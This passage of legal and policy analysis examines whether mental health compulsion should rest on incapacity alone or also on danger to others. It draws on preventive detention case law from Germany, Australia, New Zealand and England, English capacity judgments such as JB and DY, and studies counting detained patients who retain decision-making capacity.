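If detention does not depend on illness, it is awkward for acquittal to depend on it. Slobogin would judge defendants with a mental disorder by the defences available to everyone. In *A Defense of the Integrationist Test*, he pointed out that modern American criminal law, especially the Model Penal Code (an influential model statute), already judges self-defence and duress largely by what the defendant believed. He argued that these defences cover everyone with a mental disorder whom the law should excuse. In *An End to Insanity*, he added to this group defendants who lacked the mental element of the offence, such as intent, and argued that modern insanity tests excuse too many people outside it.

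Suppose Mr A hit the stranger because he thought the man was about to stab him. A court would acquit him, because the attack would have been justified if his belief had been true. The state could detain him under the preventive scheme only while he remained dangerous and still failed to see that such an attack would be a crime. After he recovered, he could go home even if he refused further tablets.

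Now suppose Mr A hit the stranger because he thought the man was reading his thoughts. The belief would not have justified an assault even if it had been true, so the court would probably convict him, though it might reduce the sentence. He could be equally ill in both cases, yet the content of his delusion would decide whether the court punished him. That is hard to defend if the purpose of excusing him is to recognise how badly psychosis affected his judgement.

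Morse and Bonnie (2013) argue for keeping the insanity defence on moral grounds in *Abolition of the Insanity Defense Violates Due Process*. They argue that courts cannot replace it by asking only whether the defendant had the required intent, or by considering his illness at sentencing. Slobogin avoids part of this criticism because his use of self-defence and duress would acquit some people who acted intentionally.

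Szmukler thinks that Slobogin's three categories might comply with the CRPD if the law applied them to everyone. He has more doubt about the scheme's test of competence to make decisions, which Slobogin calls "basic rationality and basic self-regard". To pass, a person would have to understand at least minimally the risks and benefits of a choice, give reasons that did not rest on plainly false facts, and make some effort to consider reasons for protecting himself. Mr A would pass easily, but the CRPD Committee rejects any test of this kind.

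### The CRPD Committee's reading of Article 14

The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in its *Guidelines on article 14 of the Convention* (2015), says that a state may not detain anyone on the basis of an actual or perceived impairment, even if the law also requires danger to self or others. It relies partly on the drafting history. Delegates discussed banning detention based "solely" or "exclusively" on disability. States opposed these words because they would have let a government detain a disabled person by adding another condition, such as danger. Non-governmental organisations also opposed them, and the final text omits both words.

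The committee says that everyone, disabled or not, has a duty to do no harm, and that criminal and other laws deal with those who breach it. It objects that mental health law diverts disabled people to a separate system with weaker safeguards, including weaker protection of the right to a fair trial.

This would leave Mr B with the police and the criminal courts, as the strict capacity-only rule would. But the committee goes further than that rule by also rejecting commitment to hospital for care or treatment. If Mr A relapsed, lost capacity and refused to go into hospital, doctors could not detain him there because of his illness. They could offer support and voluntary treatment, and the police could arrest him if he attacked someone. The committee also objects to findings that a defendant is unfit to stand trial or not responsible because of insanity, and to detention based on them. It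 wants courts to give disabled defendants enough support to take part in an ordinary trial. The UN human rights office took a similar position on insanity in 2009, calling for "disability-neutral" rules about a defendant's state of mind, as *The United Nations convention on the rights of persons with disabilities* explains.

A general preventive detention law could, in principle, meet the committee's objection to discrimination. But assessors might still treat a psychiatric diagnosis as a sign of danger, as Szmukler feared judges would when passing extended sentences. The law would also have to comply with the ordinary right to liberty, which protects people with and without disabilities.

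Other human rights bodies do not accept the committee's reading. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, stated in its General Comment 35 (2014) that a disability cannot in itself justify detention, but it allowed detention as a last resort when necessary and proportionate to protect the person from serious harm or prevent injury to others. WNUSP (2013), a worldwide network of people who have used psychiatric services, had tried to persuade members otherwise during drafting. A University of Sussex memorandum (2017) described a "clear divergence of views" between the two committees. The European Court of Human Rights also noted the difference in *Rooman v. Belgium* (2019) and said that the European Convention, as it currently interprets it, does not prohibit detention on the basis of impairment.

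Several governments also disagree. When Australia ratified the CRPD in 2008 and Norway in 2013, each declared that it understood the convention to allow compulsory treatment as a last resort. The Council of Europe has worked on a binding protocol on involuntary treatment, despite objections from the CRPD Committee. According to a 2019 UN report, most countries still regulate involuntary admission through mental health laws, and the criteria commonly include risk. In 2017, 111 states reported having a separate mental health law.

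### Germany and the European Convention

The European Convention is a serious obstacle to a general law like the one Slobogin wants. Article 5 lists the grounds on which a state may detain someone, and dangerousness is not one of them. A state may detain a person to prevent an offence, but the court has interpreted this to mean a specific offence, with some indication of where, when and against whom. That might justify holding Mr B briefly if he set off for his former partner's house, but it would not justify holding him for months because he might attack her some day. The clause of Article 5 that allows the detention of people "of unsound mind" also covers alcoholics, drug addicts and people with infectious diseases, so the convention treats some groups differently, as mental health law does.

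German courts can add preventive detention to a prison sentence if they think an offender will remain dangerous. In 1986 a court gave a man known as M. five years in prison for attempted murder and robbery, followed by preventive detention. At the time, a first period of preventive detention could last no more than ten years. Parliament removed the limit in 1998 and applied the change to people already detained, so the courts kept M. in detention past 2001, when he had expected to leave.

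In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found that detaining M. beyond the ten-year limit that applied when a German court sentenced him breached his right to liberty, because his original conviction could not justify the extra time. It also found that preventive detention was a penalty, and that Germany had increased it after the offence. Germany had argued that the detention served to protect the public, but M. lived in a prison wing in much the same conditions as ordinary prisoners. Germany could not rely on the ground of unsound mind either, because its own courts had found that he no longer had a serious mental disorder.

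Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2011 that the whole preventive detention system was unconstitutional and told Parliament to make it clearly different from prison and focus it on treatment. Until Parliament did so, courts could keep people in M.'s position detained only if they had a mental disorder and were highly likely to commit the most serious violent or sexual crimes.

*Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018) tested the new arrangements. The applicant had murdered a woman out jogging when he was 19 and served a ten-year sentence under juvenile law. A court then ordered preventive detention, which had not been available for young offenders like him at the time of the murder. The Grand Chamber of the European Court found no breach for the period he had spent in a new centre with therapy. It held that the state could detain him as a person of unsound mind because he had a serious disorder,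 sexual sadism. It also held that the detention was no longer a penalty, given the conditions in the centre and the aim of treating his disorder.

The sentencing court had found Ilnseher fully responsible for the murder, but his mental disorder later allowed the state to hold him after he had been punished. M. was also dangerous, but under the European Court's judgment Germany could not keep him without such a diagnosis. Preventive detention was supposed to apply to any dangerous offender, but it came to depend on mental disorder, at least in retrospective cases. Germany still does not require a disorder for orders made at sentencing, and it held roughly 600 people in preventive detention in the early 2020s.

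### Queensland's continuing detention orders

Australian governments first tried laws aimed at individual men. Gregory Kable had killed his wife and sent threatening letters from prison to relatives who were looking after his children. In 1994 New South Wales passed an Act that allowed a court to keep him in prison after his sentence, and the High Court of Australia struck it down in 1996. Kable is a useful comparison with Mr B because his threats helped persuade politicians to act, although he had already killed someone.

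Under Queensland's Dangerous Prisoners (Sexual Offenders) Act 2003, the state's Attorney-General can ask the Supreme Court to detain any prisoner serving a sentence for a serious sexual offence. Two psychiatrists examine the prisoner, but the court does not have to find a mental disorder. It must be satisfied to a high degree of probability that the prisoner poses an unacceptable risk of committing another serious sexual offence. It can then order indefinite detention, which it must review regularly, or release the prisoner under supervision.

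Robert Fardon, who had served 14 years for rape and other offences, challenged the Act in *Fardon v Attorney-General for Queensland* (2004). The High Court upheld it by six votes to one. Most of the judges distinguished it from the law aimed at Kable because it applied generally and left the Supreme Court free to refuse an order. They ruled on whether the Act was compatible with that court's constitutional role, not on whether it was fair. In 2010 the UN Human Rights Committee found Fardon's detention arbitrary, partly because he had remained in the same prison conditions under what amounted to a fresh sentence. The committee would allow some detention of people with mental disorders who had committed no crime.

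### New Zealand's orders and the Chisnall litigation

The New Zealand Government's *Government Response to Law Commission Report on Preventive Measures* describes the country's three preventive measures. A court can sentence an offender to preventive detention, a prison term with no fixed end, and the authorities can recall him at any time after his release. A court can also impose an extended supervision order when a sentence ends, with conditions similar to parole. The most restrictive measure after a sentence is a public protection order, which lets the state hold someone, potentially for life, in a secure building on prison grounds. This order is very different from Northern Ireland's order of the same name. Extended supervision and public protection orders both apply to people with past convictions for certain offences whom a court considers to be at high or very high risk of serious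 sexual or violent offending.

Mark Chisnall has spent much of his adult life in prison or other detention. After his release in 2016, the authorities used both orders against him, although he had offended before Parliament created the public protection order. According to the NZ Herald, the Court of Appeal overturned his public protection order. He accepted that he posed a high risk of serious sexual offending but did not accept that he posed a very high risk of imminent offending.

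He claimed more broadly that the legislation breached the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990, which protects people from a second penalty for the same offence. In *Attorney-General and Another v Mark David Chisnall* (2024), the Supreme Court of New Zealand upheld much of this claim by four judges to one. The majority said both orders were second penalties, and called punishing people again because of predictions "an extraordinary and truly exceptional measure".

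The majority accepted the standard supervision conditions as a justified limit on the right, even for people who had offended before the law existed. It did not accept detention, whether by a public protection order or by conditions that kept someone supervised for up to 24 hours a day. It said that retrospective detention could never be justified, and that the government had not justified detention for later offences either. A better system would use the least restrictive means for each person, make the restrictions as unlike punishment as possible, and guarantee rehabilitation. The existing orders gave no absolute right to rehabilitation or therapy.

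The Attorney-General had offered little evidence to defend the orders, and the majority said this limited what it could decide. Justice Glazebrook dissented. She preferred to treat the case as a conflict between the rights of potential victims and those of the detainee, and thought a public protection order could be rehabilitative. She also wanted to wait for the Law Commission, the government's law reform body, to finish its review.

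For fusion law, the distinction between supervision and detention gives some support to Szmukler's preference for supervision with penalties, at least for convicted people, but less to a general power to detain, even one that applies to everyone with the same history.

In *Attorney-General v Chisnall* (2025), the Supreme Court of New Zealand declared that the detention powers were inconsistent with the Bill of Rights. The declarations do not cancel the law, so courts can still make the orders. In April 2025 the Law Commission proposed replacing all three measures with a single system of supervision in the community, supervision in a residential facility, and secure detention separate from prison. The government replied that September that a single framework would probably be more coherent but that it needed to do more work before deciding. The Law Commission's *Newsletter* (2026) reported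 in February that a parliamentary committee was considering the court's declarations. The commission told the committee that the proposed system would comply with human rights and protect the public better.

New Zealand's Law Commission notes that the UN Human Rights Committee found the country's preventive detention in breach of the protection against arbitrary detention, even though a court imposes it at sentencing.

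### England's indeterminate sentences

England and Wales tried preventive detention on a much larger scale. From April 2005, courts could impose a sentence of imprisonment for public protection on an offender they considered dangerous, whether or not he had a mental disorder. The judge set a minimum term to reflect the offence. After that, the prisoner stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that holding him was no longer necessary to protect the public.

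The government expected about 900 more prisoners, but courts imposed 8,711 of these sentences. At first a judge had to presume that someone with an earlier conviction for a relevant offence was dangerous, unless that would be unreasonable. Some offenders received minimum terms of less than two years. Parliament gave judges more discretion in 2008 and abolished the sentence in 2012, but not for people already serving it.

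Many prisoners could not get a place on the courses that the Parole Board expected them to complete. In *James, Wells and Lee v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that their detention had become arbitrary while they waited for a chance to show that they were safer. The case illustrates a practical problem for Slobogin's scheme, because regular review does little for a detainee who has no way to produce new evidence about himself.

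At the end of March 2025, more than 12 years after abolition, prisons still held about 2,500 people on this sentence, according to Ministry of Justice figures. About 1,000 had never been released. The rest had gone back to prison after release, often for breaking their licence conditions. The House of Commons Justice Committee recommended in 2022 that courts resentence them all, but ministers refused because doing so might release dangerous people. Parliament shortened the licence period in 2024, which helps those in the community more than those who have never left prison.

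### Past convictions and the return of mental disorder

All of these systems depend on a criminal conviction. Mr B could enter one only after committing a serious enough offence, and threats might not be enough. Mr A's position would depend on whether the police had prosecuted him for the assault and whether the offence qualified. Even then, his illness might lead to an acquittal. Supporters of general preventive detention therefore cannot use these systems to show that it would work before a first conviction, which is when capacity-only law leaves the largest gap.

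Requiring a conviction makes sense if the purpose is to limit the state's power. It gives a court a proven act from which to assess risk and assures law-abiding people that they will not be detained because of their personality or circumstances. But it does not resolve the original complaint of a double standard unless the legislature also repeals its risk-based mental health law.

Several of these systems also bring back mental disorder as a condition of detention. Kansas requires a mental abnormality or personality disorder, and German courts could continue detention retrospectively only if the person had a disorder. New Zealand's public protection order requires a "severe disturbance in behavioural functioning", including a strong urge to offend and poor self-control. In their *Cross Appellant Submissions on Cross Appeal* (2022), Chisnall's lawyers described the New Zealand regimes as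 relying on "risks arising from behavioural disorders".

Courts accept this condition because a state that is treating a disorder can more easily argue that detention is not a second punishment. But the condition also lets a state detain a capable person because of a diagnosis, which a general law was meant to end. Queensland and England avoided this by relying on risk alone. England is the clearer warning about scale, because ordinary judges there applied the test to thousands of people within a few years.

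## Counting danger to others within the capacity test

A reformer can keep incapacity as the only ground for compulsion and still think the gap in protection for others is smaller than it looks. On this view, many dangerous patients seem to have capacity only because the assessor has defined their decision too narrowly. A psychiatrist who asks a man about his tablets and their side effects may conclude that he can decide whether to take them, even if he has no idea what happens to other people when he stops.

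### Harm to others as relevant information

The most important English example is *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), a UK Supreme Court case about sexual relations. JB was 38 and autistic, with brain damage attributed to severe epilepsy. He lived in supported accommodation and badly wanted a sexual partner. Staff accompanied him when he went out because he fixated on particular women, touched some of them inappropriately and sought out vulnerable ones. A psychologist thought there was a high risk of him committing a sexual assault without support.

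JB knew how sex works, that it could lead to pregnancy or infection, and that he could refuse it. But he did not understand how the other person's consent worked, and told the psychologist that a woman who had agreed to sex could not change her mind halfway through.

The first judge found that he had capacity to consent to sex. The Court of Appeal thought she had asked the wrong question, because JB wanted to start sexual relationships and was not responding to someone else's proposal. It asked whether he could decide to "engage in" sexual relations, and the Supreme Court agreed. The reasoning went like this:

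1. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the information relevant to a decision includes its reasonably foreseeable consequences.
2. Those include consequences for other people. If JB had sex with a woman who did not consent, he might go to prison and she would suffer serious harm.
3. JB therefore had to understand that the other person must be able to consent and must go on consenting throughout, and he had to be able to use or weigh that fact.
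4. If an impairment of his mind or brain prevented this, he lacked capacity.

On the available evidence JB failed the test, though the court sent the case back to the first judge for a final ruling. The result could be harsh, because a man who lacks this capacity must go without sex. The Act does not let anyone else consent to it on his behalf.

JB's barrister argued that the Act exists to protect the person who may lack capacity, and that the public should rely on the criminal law. The court held that the protection offered by criminal law was no reason to leave harm to others out of the relevant information. Supporters of a strict capacity-only rule can accept this ruling because it only affects who counts as capable, and they would still leave capable people to the criminal law.

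The same reasoning could apply to psychiatric treatment. In the Court of Protection's *Bristol City Council v CC & Ors* (2026), Mrs Justice Theis treated the general part of the JB judgment as the correct approach to capacity in all cases. That part includes the passage on consequences for others. If the reasoning did apply, an assessor would have to ask a patient who refuses an antipsychotic what a relapse might mean for other people.

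Mr A can answer that question, and he has taken the answer into account. Suppose instead that he accepted his diagnosis and could describe the drug's effects accurately, but a lingering delusion made him certain that the stranger had attacked him. An assessor who asked only about his own health might find that he had capacity, but one who followed JB would probably find that he lacked it, because he could not understand what he might do to someone else. The broader test does close the gap for patients like this.

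Counting danger to others within the capacity test does not change the result for Mr B, because he knows that an attack would hurt his former partner and his threats depend on her knowing it too.

The Supreme Court also said that an assessor should not expect a person with an impairment to foresee more consequences than people with full capacity normally do. Expecting a person to foresee harm to others seems to fall within that limit, since such harm matters to some physical treatments as well. A lorry driver with epilepsy who refuses medication ought to understand what a seizure at the wheel could do to other road users. If he does, he may still refuse the tablets, and the licensing authority can stop him driving. But Mr A's danger to others comes from being in the street, which does not require a licence.

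### Knowing that something is wrong and being able to stop

A person who understands the relevant information may still be unable to use or weigh it. Someone who wanted to treat Mr B without his consent might therefore argue that his disorder stops him from using what he knows when he is angry. English judges have considered similar arguments about men with a history of sexual offending.

The Court of Protection case *ZZ (Capacity)* (2024) concerned ZZ, a 20-year-old man with a mild learning disability and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who had been convicted of sexually assaulting a five-year-old relative. He knew that a partner could withdraw her consent, but an expert doubted whether he could always stop if she did. The first judge thought that failing to overcome an urge had nothing to do with capacity. Mrs Justice Theis decided that the first judge had not dealt properly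 with the evidence that ZZ's impairments contributed to his impulsiveness, and she sent the case back for reconsideration.

Her judgment also quotes a 2023 case with the opposite outcome. PN, a man with autism and a learning disability, touched women without their consent. Mr Justice Poole found that he had capacity to engage in sexual relations, because he controlled himself in front of his brother and others whose disapproval he wanted to avoid. Poole attributed his lapses to his character and outlook, not his impairments. He warned judges not to let the wish to protect others distort their assessment of capacity, and said it was an "unpalatable truth" that some people with capacity commit sexual assault.

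The Court of Appeal later reasoned similarly in the case of a man known as ZX. According to a case note on Mondaq, the court held that his offending history did not by itself show that he was unable to understand or weigh information about consent, and that the Court of Protection should not become an arm of the criminal justice system. The Court of Appeal ordered a new psychiatric assessment because the expert had misread the ZZ judgment and set the standard too high.

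If Mr B loses his temper only with his former partner, and not with police officers or psychiatrists, a court would probably see him as it saw PN. The outcome would also depend on which decision was at issue. He refuses therapy calmly, in a consulting room, so an urge that overcomes him during an argument does not affect that decision. An assessor could instead ask whether he can decide about contact with his former partner. A man whose disorder caused uncontrollable rages in every setting might lack that capacity, and a court could then restrict the contact. But that finding would not authorise therapy, which would achieve little without his cooperation anyway.

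### Demanding more understanding when the stakes are high

The approach in JB adds to what a person has to understand. An assessor can also require a better understanding when a mistake would be more serious, which is often called a sliding scale. The code of practice for the Mental Capacity Act states that understanding the relevant information is even more important if a decision could have serious or grave consequences. The Supreme Court applied this to JB and counted the consequences for possible victims as well as for him.

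An expert committee went further in a 2023 report to the Norwegian government. Norway's law lets patients with capacity refuse psychiatric care unless they are a danger to their own life or to the life or health of others. Drawing on Norwegian Supreme Court decisions, the committee said the assessor should consider whether the patient has insight into his illness and the consequences of his choice, and whether he acts on that insight. The more serious the consequences for himself or others, the better he must understand them.

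The committee thought that the authorities had not explained this properly when the law changed in 2017. As a result, assessors may have given too little weight to serious harm to others when the risk was not high enough for the danger exception. In Norway, the sliding scale therefore supplements the danger exception. Under a strict capacity-only law, it would also have to cover the cases that the exception covers in Norway.

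The scale matters most for patients who deny past violence. Suppose a man with schizophrenia refuses medication and insists he has never hurt anyone, although his records describe two assaults. If a relapse would only make him withdrawn, his mistake about the past might not matter much. If a relapse might lead to a third assault, he cannot make a realistic decision without accepting that the first two happened. But he may deny them for reasons unrelated to his illness, such as shame, fear of prosecution, or an error in the records. Under the English Act the assessor must show that an impairment makes him unable to understand, and his refusal to admit the assaults is poor evidence of that.

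Mr A admits the assault, which would count in his favour. An assessor using a sliding scale might then ask how he would recognise a relapse, how quickly the last one developed, and whom he would call. Good answers would make a finding of capacity more convincing, but the scale does not specify how good they must be. Two careful psychiatrists could agree about what Mr A said and still disagree about whether his answers were good enough for a decision that might lead to a stranger's death.

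Mr B would pass however high the assessor set the standard, because he already understands everything he needs to.

A legislature can also choose a test that is easier to meet than incapacity and apply it whatever the stakes. Scotland requires "significantly impaired decision-making ability" for compulsion. Stavert and McKay point out in *Unified mental health and capacity law* that doctors there can still force a particular treatment on a patient who has capacity to refuse it.

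### Lasting values and present wishes

The CRPD refers to a person's "will and preferences" without defining either term. Szmukler takes "will" to mean a person's deeply held and largely stable beliefs, values and commitments, and a "preference" to mean what the person wants at the moment. Illness can bring the two into conflict. He argues that the more an act based on a present preference would threaten the person's will, the stronger the case for intervening to carry out that will. He compares this with an advance directive, in which people ask to have their settled wishes followed if they later say something different.

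This lets doctors consider other people without treating the patient merely as a threat. If a man with psychosis wants to attack a brother he loves, that preference contradicts his will, so stopping him is in his best interests.

Szmukler cites a similar idea from the legal philosopher Victor Tadros, that the insanity verdict fits best when a violent act is radically contrary to the person's deep values. Together, these views would divide patients the same way before and after an offence. Doctors could treat a man in advance if his violence conflicted with his settled values, and a court could excuse him afterwards. A man whose violence fitted his values would probably have capacity beforehand and be responsible afterwards.

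If Mr A relapsed, his wish to hit a stranger would contradict what he believes when he is well, so treatment would be justified as soon as he lost capacity. While he is well, he does not want to hurt anyone or to live with the drug's side effects. Both views are settled, and he has decided how to balance them. A psychiatrist who said that Mr A's true will was to take the drug would be choosing between his values for him.

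Whether Mr B's threats conflict with his will depends on facts that may be hard to establish. If he has hated his former partner for years, his will and his preference agree, and Szmukler would leave him to the criminal law. If he is horrified after each outburst and wants to stop frightening her, a psychiatrist could argue that the threats do not express his will. But personality disorder is a lasting pattern, so his anger may be as settled as his remorse. An assessor would be tempted to treat the remorse as his real will because it is more appealing.

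### Confining someone mainly to protect others

English courts have stretched best interests in a way that depends less on the person's values. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a hospital or care home can obtain authority to deprive someone of liberty if the person lacks capacity to decide about being there, and if the detention is in their best interests and is necessary and proportionate to prevent harm to them. The Act does not include harm to others among these grounds.

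In 2019 Mrs Justice Lieven had to decide whether the Court of Protection could authorise close supervision in the community for two men leaving secure psychiatric care. Staff would accompany one of them, SR, to stop him drinking and reoffending. She thought it a "false dichotomy" to separate protecting the public from caring for SR, because a new offence might send him back to hospital. 39 Essex Chambers' case note, *Birmingham CC v SR; Lancashire CC v JTA* (2019), points out that this reasoning was not essential to the result, since both men needed the supervision to manage everyday life, and warns that the Mental Capacity Act "is not a policing statute".

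The Court of Protection considered the idea in *DY v A City Council & Anor* (2022), which concerned a man much more like Mr B. DY was in his twenties, with autism, anxiety and a diagnosis of paedophilia, and had pleaded guilty to sexually assaulting a girl under 13. He lived in a care home, and male staff went with him whenever he left it. His lawyers argued that the real purpose of this supervision was to protect the public. Mrs Justice Judd accepted that protecting the public would not be a lawful purpose, but found that the main aim was to prevent harm to DY, who would be distressed and might harm himself if he reoffended, and might also face revenge attacks.

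DY won anyway, because the judge found that he had capacity to decide about his care. His carers had argued that he contradicted himself and did not think things through, but the judge replied that many people with capacity do the same. A psychiatrist had found that DY understood his offending and its consequences, and DY had said in that assessment that he was terrified of prison. The judge accepted that he was at high risk of offending again, but said that any new offence was a matter for the criminal justice system. The authority to confine him ended. Staff could still offer him the same support, and a court order restricting his contact with children stayed in force for a few more months.

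These rulings allow confinement that protects others as long as it also protects the person confined. But almost anyone who commits a violent offence risks prison, retaliation and regret, so the condition is easy to meet. Szmukler's version is narrower, because it requires evidence that the person himself would reject the violence.

The Law Commission called it "somewhat artificial" to reason that not harming others is in a person's own interests because he might face legal proceedings if he did. It wanted a replacement scheme to allow confinement explicitly because of harm to others. In November 2018, however, the House of Lords voted by 202 to 188 to tie the new scheme to harm to the person confined, and the government did not try to reverse the vote. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *George Orwell and best interests*, a commentary on DY, therefore predicts that the artificial reasoning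 will continue. A draft code of practice from 2022 gives the example of a care home resident who might attack another resident and suffer retaliation.

The commentary also raises the question of whether the English courts have already created most of what supporters of fusion want. If Parliament simply repealed the Mental Health Act, the Mental Capacity Act might allow detention and treatment that took account of risk to the patient and to others. That seems plausible for patients who lack capacity, but DY would still have gone free.

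### Whether this is a risk test under another name

Critics object that counting danger to others within the capacity test lets the state detain people for being dangerous while claiming to detain them for being unable to decide. In JB the Supreme Court distinguished the English test, which examines how a person reaches a decision, from an "outcome" approach, under which an assessor treats a decision as incompetent because he disagrees with it. If a person must understand more when the danger to others is greater, the outcome seems to matter again. Two men could understand the same drug equally well, and one could lose the right to refuse it because he is violent when ill.

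One reply is that the two men face different decisions. Someone deciding about heart surgery has to understand more than someone deciding about a blood test, and that is not usually called discrimination. This is a good defence of including harm to others in the relevant information, because the violent man has an extra fact to consider and can show that he has considered it. It is a weaker defence of requiring him to understand the same facts better, since he cannot know when his understanding is good enough.

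A sliding scale can also have the odd result that a patient has capacity to accept a drug but not to refuse it. Its defenders can avoid this by setting the standard according to what is at stake in the decision as a whole. Mr A would then need the same understanding to accept the drug as to refuse it. If he accepted it without that understanding, doctors would have to treat him under the procedures for people who lack capacity, which would burden everyone but rarely change the treatment.

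The discrimination objection applies here too. The first judge in JB had pointed out that the law does not judge people without cognitive impairments in advance. The Supreme Court answered that the need for consent applies to everyone, so there was no separate standard for disabled people. Mental Capacity Law and Policy describes the choice of relevant information as partly a judgement about values, which is a good reason to ask the same of everyone. But only people with an impairment can fail the test. Nobody can restrict a man with no diagnosis who shares JB's views about consent until he acts on them or gives a court some other reason to intervene.

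The practical objection is that frightened assessors will raise the standard until a dangerous patient fails. DY's carers did something like this, and so did the expert in ZX's case. Judges corrected both mistakes, which suggests that an explicit list of relevant information gives patients a basis for challenging an assessment. But most patients never reach a senior judge. The Richardson Committee was also warned that doctors might stretch the meaning of incapacity, and a sliding scale would give them a respectable way to do so.

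A hidden risk test also has drawbacks that an open one does not. Under an open risk exception, a tribunal has to find that the person is dangerous, and he can dispute the evidence. If doctors instead argue that he is incapable because of the danger he poses, the dispute is about how well he understands. The doctors bear the burden of proof, but he may explain himself very well and still lose, because the real worry is what he will do. To bring Mr A within the law while he is well, an assessor would have to find him unable to make a decision that he can explain more fully than most patients can explain theirs.

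## How many such patients there are and how well violence can be predicted

How many dangerous people a capacity-only law would leave at large depends partly on how many patients are dangerous but have capacity. Official statistics seldom record both capacity and danger for the same patient, so the best evidence comes from researchers' interviews with people already in hospital.

### Detained patients who have capacity

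King's College London's *New study into decision-making capacity in patients admitted to psychiatric hospitals* (2008) describes research by Gareth Owen and colleagues on consecutive admissions to three London wards over 16 months. They assessed most patients within a few days, by clinical interview or with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). In this structured interview, the assessor explains the illness and the treatment options, then scores how well patients understand them, apply them to their own situation, reason about them and express a choice. Of 338 patients, 60% lacked capacity, according to NEJM Clinician. Among those with schizophrenia, 81% lacked capacity, as did 97% of those with mania.

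In 2009 the team looked more closely at the 200 patients its researcher had interviewed. The hospital had detained 80 of them, and 12 of those (15%) had capacity. Five of the 12 had probably lacked capacity on admission and then recovered quickly. Two more, who knew the services well, had got themselves detained to be sure of a bed. The other five had recently behaved in ways that suggested a risk of self-harm (four patients) or violence (one), and staff could not tell what they intended.

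So only one detained patient in 80 clearly resembled the hard case for a capacity-only law. If that share held for the roughly 50,000 detentions a year in England in the mid-2010s, there would be about 600 such cases a year. But this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single patient, and the sample is statistically compatible with anything from about 20 to 3,400 cases a year.

The study may also have missed some such patients. Patients who were not interviewed refused treatment more often than those who were. The researchers judged capacity on a sliding scale, so they may have classed some dangerous patients as incapable who would have had capacity under a fixed standard.

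The same data show that violent patients with capacity often accept help. Of the 200 patients, 45 had been physically aggressive in the two weeks before admission or after it, and 11 of these had capacity. Nine of the 11 were in hospital without being detained, including all five who had injured someone. Among patients with capacity, those who refused treatment were more likely to be detained, but those who had recently been violent were not. None of the 12 detained patients with capacity had a personality disorder as the main diagnosis, so the sample contained nobody like Mr B.

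Other studies found a broadly similar share of patients with capacity soon after admission and a higher share later. Brown, Tulloch and colleagues (2013), in *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, searched the records of 17,744 admissions to the mental health trust that includes the Maudsley Hospital. Of the assessed patients under section 2 of the Mental Health Act 1983, which allows a short detention for assessment, 84.6% lacked capacity. Under section 3, which allows longer detention for treatment, 67.5% did. Roughly a third of the assessed section 3 patients therefore seem to have had capacity while the hospital could treat them against their will.

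These percentages should be interpreted cautiously because staff had recorded a capacity assessment in only 9.8% of admissions. They probably assessed patients whose capacity they doubted, and they usually recorded either no criteria or arbitrary ones. Some assessments concerned money, housing or physical health instead of psychiatric care.

*Treatment decision-making capacity in non-consensual psychiatric treatment* (Mandarelli, 2017) tested 131 involuntary patients in Italy with the MacCAT-T and found that 22% had a high level of capacity, including 32% of those with bipolar disorder and 9% of those with schizophrenia and related disorders. A high level meant scoring above 75% on understanding, appreciation and reasoning, and getting full marks for expressing a choice. The MacCAT-T has no official pass mark, and some patients who scored lower might well pass a legal test of capacity.

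The share of patients with capacity is higher when voluntary patients are included. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* cites one review of 37 studies in which a median of 71% of psychiatric patients had the capacity to make treatment decisions. In another review, estimates for schizophrenia and similar disorders ranged from 26% to 67%. Much of that spread comes from differences in study design and measurement.

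Mr A would not appear in any of these hospital samples, because he is well and living at home. The group most like him is people under community treatment orders, which require patients living outside hospital to accept treatment. Researchers who interviewed ten such people with the MacCAT-T found that three were competent to decide about their treatment, compared with eight of ten matched voluntary patients. The sample is far too small for a national estimate, but it suggests that people like Mr A exist.

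### Norway's count of danger to others

Norway has a danger exception to its capacity rule, but its records may not show how many patients have capacity and are dangerous to others. According to the 2023 expert report to the Norwegian government, danger to others was a recorded ground for compulsory care for 665 people in 2020, about 10% of everyone under compulsory care that year.

Doctors can record danger for a patient who also lacks capacity, so the figure includes an unknown number of people whom a capacity-only law would also cover. A psychotic man who has attacked his neighbour, for example, may well be dangerous and lack capacity.

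It may also leave out some of these patients. The expert committee found that clinicians hesitate to write "danger to others" because the label stigmatises patients and can damage the relationship that treatment depends on. Clinicians can usually avoid the label if the patient lacks capacity. One health trust told the committee that if staff had not assessed danger early in a patient's stay, they might not consider it when the patient regained capacity and the compulsory care ended. A capable but dangerous patient could then go home with no record of the danger.

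Records from one hospital narrow the range a little. In *Vilkår om manglende samtykkekompetanse i psykisk helsevern* ("The requirement of lacking capacity to consent in mental health care"), Vittersø and Siqveland (2023) analysed 4,432 admissions to the acute psychiatric department of Akershus University Hospital, near Oslo, between March 2021 and November 2022. They read 558 sets of notes and found 25 patients (0.6% of admissions) who had to be allowed to leave because they had capacity, did not want to be admitted and did not meet the danger criterion.

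The danger criterion was used in 384 admissions, of which 213 involved danger to others, 160 danger to the patient's own life and 11 both. Vittersø and Siqveland counted these admissions separately but did not divide them by capacity, so at most 224 admissions (5%) could have involved a capable person held because of danger to others. The true number was probably much lower, since schizophrenia and related disorders were the most common diagnoses in the danger group, and many people with these disorders lack capacity when acutely ill. The hospital's records also could not show how many people doctors in the community had decided not to refer.

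### Forensic patients

Estimates for forensic patients vary even more. Brown and colleagues found that 16 of 78 assessed patients under criminal sections (20.5%) lacked capacity, close to the 24% in the forensic hospital study that Campbell and Rix cited. In New Zealand, about two thirds of the 109 forensic patients whom researchers interviewed in hospitals and in the community had capacity.

*Treatment Decision-Making Capacity in Forensic vs Non-forensic Psychiatric Patients* (Marazia, Rucci and colleagues, 2022) used a stricter standard for violence. It covered 160 forensic patients in Austria, Germany, Italy, Poland and England, all of whom had schizophrenia or a related disorder and had committed a homicide, an attempted homicide or an assault that caused serious injury. The comparison group was 139 patients with similar diagnoses who had never committed such violence. Using essentially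 the same cut-off as Mandarelli, the study found high capacity in 34.4% of the forensic patients and 41.7% of the others. Marazia and colleagues concluded that the two groups had comparable abilities. A record of serious violence is therefore poor evidence that a patient cannot decide about treatment.

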